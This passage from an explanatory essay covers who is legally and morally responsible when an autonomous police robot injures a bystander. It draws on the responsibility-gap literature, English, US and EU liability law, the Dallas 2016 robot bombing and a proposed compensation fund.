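If it does find a breach, Boston Dynamics can use four remedies, none of which is certain to stop a robot during a protest.

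| Remedy | Likely effect on a robot in the street |
|---|---|
| Cancel the warranty | None until something breaks |
| Withhold software updates | None at first, though security faults would remain |
| End the software licence | The customer loses the right to run the software, but the robot may keep working unless the maker can disable it |
| Sue the customer | None that evening, because a court case takes months or years |

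Together these could make a fleet expensive to keep for years, which may deter a department that depends on the manufacturer for repairs. They would matter less to a government that expected to need the robots for only a week.

A remote shutdown would be quicker, but police would be reluctant to buy robots that a company could switch off in the middle of an operation. An attacker who stole the company's access could switch them off too. It might be better to disable only the weapon mount, or to have the software refuse to operate any attachment that the manufacturer has not approved. A customer could still strap on a launcher with its own battery and radio, and Spot's software would treat it as ordinary cargo.

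Terms of sale also bind only the customers of companies that impose them. Isaacs and colleagues report that Ghost Robotics, another American maker of robot dogs, has demonstrated one with a firearm. Nexwise sells the net launcher as a feature. If Boston Dynamics refuses an order, a police force can go to a competitor with weaker terms and perhaps a less reliable robot. A protester whom the robot injures usually has no right to enforce the contract, because it is between the seller and the buyer.

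## Who answers when a police robot injures someone?

Suppose police are clearing Station Square after a demonstration, and a nurse on her way home raises her umbrella to keep gas off her face. A robot's software classifies her as an attacker and fires a net. She falls down three steps and breaks her hip. An officer supervising the robot from a desk had about a second to stop it. The nurse wants to know why it happened, and wants somebody to pay for the months she can't work.

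Six people or organisations helped bring about the shot:

| Who | What they probably knew | What they could have changed | Law that may reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | That the robots could fire by themselves, and perhaps how often they were wrong | Whether to send them, and whether to lock the launchers | Criminal law if reckless; civil claims |
| Operator | What his screen showed | Almost nothing in one second | The same, but his fault would be hard to prove |
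| Police force | Test results, complaints and staffing | Training, rules, and the number of robots per operator | Civil claims; in Britain, health and safety law |
| Manufacturer | How the robot behaved in tests | The design, including a lock that needs human approval | Product liability |
| Software supplier | The detector's error rate, but perhaps not that it would trigger a net | The detector and the warnings sold with it | Product liability, at least in the EU |
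| Official who approved the purchase | What the police and the manufacturer told her | Whether to buy, and on what conditions | Usually only discipline or the voters |

The operator was closest to the shot but had the least power over it. The people who could most easily have prevented it had made their decisions weeks or years earlier.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and are free to act differently. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the instruction manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

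Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. Matthias imagined a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Neither the maker nor the parents had told it to gallop. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

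Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in war. In *Killer robots* (2007), he considered three candidates for blame and rejected each:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. If it really makes its own choices, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the weapon out, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
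- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thought this mattered because the least we owe people we kill is that somebody takes responsibility for the decision. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person was and why the decision was made. The nurse survived, but she could reasonably ask for the same.

Both arguments fit today's police robots less well than they seem to. Matthias's argument depends on machines that change their own rules while in use, whereas a police robot's detector might change only when somebody updates it. Testers could have measured how often the detector mistakes peaceful people for attackers. A commander who knew that rate would have known the robot was likely to net somebody like the nurse, even though nobody could have predicted that it would net her at 21:14. Sparrow excused the programmers only if they had not been negligent.

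Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's argument covers only robots that can set their own goals, and that no military robot at the time could do so. A robot that fires when a threat score passes 0.9 is applying a threshold that a person chose.

### Filling the gap

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) reviews the debate about lethal autonomous weapons. It separates easy cases, in which somebody used the machine to commit a crime, from hard cases, in which the machine caused harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly.

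The nurse's case is probably neither, because somebody was careless. If the robot used the detector from the earlier crowd of 5,000, more than two-thirds of its alerts would be false, and sending the robot out with an unlocked launcher would be negligent. The case would be hard if the police had tested the robot thoroughly, found one false shot in a million, and trained the operator well, but the robot still fired at her. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap in military AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

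Some writers would fill the gap with command responsibility, the rule that military commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The United Nations' principles on police use of force contain a similar rule for superior officers. But both rules assume that a subordinate did something unlawful. A robot cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind, so command responsibility would not apply to its actions unless lawmakers changed the rule. They could make commanders answerable for deploying a robot they knew or should have known was likely to injure people unlawfully.

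Champagne and Tonkens propose that a high-ranking person accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even things she could not have predicted. They call this a "blank check" and see it as one of the burdens of a prestigious job. They argue that blaming her for harm she did not cause, which would ordinarily be scapegoating, can be fair if she agreed to it with full information.

British police law already has a similar rule for compensation. A chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty, even if the chief did nothing wrong, and the money comes from police funds. The idea works less well for punishment. A criminal court would not convict a chief of a crime she did not commit just because she had signed a form, and most people would be uneasy if it did.

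*A Moral Bind?* examines a related proposal and questions whether it would work in practice, given the incentives inside armed forces. A police chief whose promotion depends on adopting robots may sign without reading the test results. Her signature can prevent injuries only if she can refuse to sign without damaging her career.

### Blaming the nearest human

Even when responsibility is spread over many people, the public often blames one of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human.

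One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

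In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on that model.

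The third case involves a machine closer to a police robot. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down. Within days the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

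In all three cases, the people blamed had made real mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. She wrote about how the public and the press assign blame, not about legal liability, and a few chosen accidents can't show how often blame falls this way. She also gives a counter-example, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because investigators had traced the fault before the story reached the newspapers.

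Suppose the robot in Station Square had requested approval, and the operator had looked at the raised umbrella for eight seconds and pressed "yes". The log would contain his name, the time and his electronic signature, but it might not include the manager who gave him 30 robots to supervise. Better records of human approval make it easier to blame the person who approved, so a fair log would also record how many robots the operator was supervising and how many requests were waiting.

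Adensamer and Klausner want the debate about automated policing to pay more attention to organisations' responsibility and to the rights of employees who have to use the software. For a robot operator, those rights could include refusing more robots than he can safely supervise, and protection from discipline if he takes longer than the software's expected time.

### Criminal charges

In the nurse's case, a prosecutor would have trouble finding someone to charge. Under English law, a person commits assault only if they intended the force or were reckless, meaning they foresaw the risk and unreasonably took it. The operator had no time to foresee the risk. The commander might have been reckless if she had read in the report that most of the robot's alerts were false and unlocked the launchers anyway. She would have a stronger defence if she had not read it, so the rule gives commanders some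 reason to avoid reading such reports.

If the nurse had died, prosecutors could have considered gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require them to prove that the defendant foresaw the risk. But they would have had to show that one person's negligence was bad enough to be criminal, and when six people or organisations contribute to a mistake, there may be no single failure that serious.

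It can be hard to hold any one person responsible for a police injury even when no robot is involved. In July 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, after mistaking him for a suspected suicide bomber. The surveillance officers were unsure who he was, the commanders relied on what they heard over the radio, and the officers who fired relied on the commanders. Prosecutors charged none of them. But in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under health and safety law of failing to protect the public, and the judge fined it £175,000 and ordered it to pay £385,000 in costs.

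A similar prosecution would suit a robot case well, because it would depend on whether the organisation took reasonable care, not on what any individual was thinking. But de Menezes's family still felt that nobody had answered for his death, and the fine came from public money.

### Suing the police

A civil claim is easier to prove and pays the injured person. The nurse also has a useful precedent in English law. In 2008, officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail 76-year-old passer-by. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the police had a duty to take reasonable care not to injure her and had breached it. The nurse could argue that the police were negligent in using an unreliable robot near people going home.

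The nurse might also sue for battery, meaning unlawful force. An officer who hits the wrong person in self-defence or to protect someone else can escape liability if he honestly and reasonably believed that person was attacking. When software releases the net, it is unclear whose belief a court should examine, because the commander had no belief about the nurse. A court might ask whether it was reasonable to trust the robot, which would make the robot's test results relevant.

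In the United States, someone injured by a police robot who sued the officers would face qualified immunity, which protects police from federal civil rights claims unless they violated a "clearly established" right. In practice, this usually means that an earlier court decided a nearly identical case. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), in which officers released a police dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police could not set a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the man lost because the court found the two situations too different.

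No court seems to have decided a case about a robot that netted a bystander on its own, so the officers would probably have immunity. Each new sensor or software feature could also let them argue that the next case is different. Even when officers lose such cases, their employers nearly always pay.

Cities do not have qualified immunity, but under a 1978 Supreme Court decision they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Robots may make this easier to prove. A city can say that an officer who threw a punch ignored his training, but a robot fires on its own because the department bought it and turned that function on. The nurse would still have to show that netting her violated the Constitution.

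Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing the blame according to what went wrong:

| What happened | Who should pay, on their proposal |
|---|---|
| Police used a working robot for a harmful purpose | The police, and sometimes the vendor if it should have foreseen the abuse and added a lock |
| Police gave it a proper task and it malfunctioned | Usually the vendor, unless the police used it for something it was not designed for or in a dangerous place |
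| It completed a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way | Perhaps both |

The nurse's injury could go in the second row or the third. The police would say the robot malfunctioned, because it fired at someone harmless. The vendor would answer that the detector worked within its published error rate, and that the police had deployed the robot in a crowd. A court might have to decide what counts as a malfunction before it could decide who pays.

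Isaacs and colleagues see no evidence that robots are better than people at judging whether someone is a threat, so they propose that police who leave that judgement to software should face more liability. Many lawyers would do the opposite with self-driving cars, moving liability from the driver to the manufacturer as the car does more of the driving. Greater liability would give police a reason to supervise the robots closely. But it should fall on the police department, since holding the officer at the desk liable would create another moral crumple zone.

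### Suing the manufacturer

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The nurse could claim from the maker of the robot or from the supplier of a defective detector built into it. Because the manufacturer, Nexwise, is outside the EU, she could also claim from the importer.

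The nurse would have to show that the robot was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Under this test, a warning in the manual that the detector makes mistakes would not automatically protect the manufacturer, because the nurse never saw the manual and did not agree to the risk.

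The directive's rules on evidence may help her most. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and fault reports, in a form she can understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

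The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. A neural network that even its maker can't fully explain is an example of such complexity.

Manufacturers also remain liable for faults introduced by updates they control. A police force that substantially modified the robot, perhaps by retraining its detector, could itself count as the manufacturer.

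But the disclosure rule applies only to the defendant in a product liability claim. If an injured person sues the manufacturer and the police hold the log, she must rely on national law to get it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence too, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal. Robots put on the market before the December date stay under a 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the defect without these presumptions.

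### What happened after Dallas

When American police killed a man with a robot in 2016, humans had clearly made the decision. On 7 July, Micah Johnson shot dead five officers in Dallas during a protest against police shootings, then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police steered a bomb disposal robot carrying a pound of C4 explosive towards him and detonated the charge.

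The police chief, David Brown, said soon afterwards that he had decided to use the robot because negotiations had failed, according to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that the command staff agreed to use it. Both can be true, since a chief may consult senior officers before deciding, but an official account would make clear who proposed using the robot and whether anyone objected.

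In January 2018 prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that the authorities had refused news organisations' requests for records, including the autopsies, surveillance video and transcripts of the negotiations, because the investigation was still open. When it ended, little more was known about the decision to use the robot, and no full account seems to have followed.

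The grand jury's decision is unsurprising, because Johnson had killed five people and was still a threat. But a grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges, not whether there was another way to end the standoff or what rules should govern future uses of robots. An injured bystander would have a much stronger claim than Johnson's family, but she could face the same refusal to release records.

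Injuries from robots moving on their own have been minor, as far as the public record shows. In the same week as the Dallas killing, a Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 136 kilograms collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said the robot knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot swerved to avoid him and he ran into it. The company apologised, and the shopping centre temporarily withdrew the robots. No court appears to have decided which account was right, and there seems to be no later published judgment on an injury by a police or security robot acting on its own.

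### What the injured person would need

Before each deployment, one named commander should sign for the robots. The form should state which of them carry weapons, whether any can fire without approval, and what error rate the tests found, so that the commander cannot claim she didn't know the test results. She must also have the power to refuse to deploy the robots. Otherwise, the police force will simply have shifted the blame for their failures from the operator to a commander who could not have prevented them.

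The nurse also has to be able to identify the robot. A large identification number on every side would help, since someone lying under a net may see only its legs. Drones also need a radio identifier because nobody on the ground can read a number 50 metres up. In *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), two football fans said that riot police had beaten and pepper-sprayed them. The officers wore helmets and had no individual identification, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had not investigated thoroughly enough to make up for this. Identical robots without numbers would make it similarly hard to establish which one injured someone.

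After an injury, the police should have to preserve the records immediately and take the robot out of service without updating it. The manufacturer should have to keep a copy of the exact software version. The injured person or her lawyer should receive the relevant records within a fixed time, even during a criminal investigation, unless a judge agrees to a delay. In Dallas, an open investigation kept the records secret for more than a year.

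Somebody outside the police then has to establish what happened. Many countries have bodies that investigate complaints against officers, but their investigators are used to interviewing witnesses and may never have examined a neural network. They would need the legal power to get test data and software from the manufacturer, and engineers who could feed the recorded images back into the detector. If it classes the nurse as an attacker again, the engineers can change the picture, for example by removing the umbrella, to find out what triggered the shot. Isaacs and colleagues recommend an independent, public review after every use of force by a robot, which would also reveal shots fired by mistake that hurt nobody.

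Finally, the nurse should not have to win a lawsuit to be compensated. Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in the 1980s and funds with a tax on vaccines. Robot makers and police departments would pay into the fund, and qualified immunity would not apply because the claim would be against the fund. The fund would also cover the hard case in which nobody was careless. Matthias observed that society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

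Isaacs and colleagues want regulators to set a levy for each robot product based on its safety features and past claims, so that makers and buyers have a reason to prevent injuries. Suppose a country had 1,000 police robots, and they injured five people a year at an average cost of £40,000 per injury. A flat levy of £200 per robot a year would cover this. But if one model accounted for 100 of the robots and four of the injuries, its owners should pay £1,600 per robot and other owners about £44.

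A police force might still treat the levy as a fee that lets it use robots carelessly, particularly if taxpayers fund it. The nurse should therefore keep her right to sue, with any payment from the fund deducted from what she wins. The fund could also reclaim its money from the police or the manufacturer if the investigator found either at fault.
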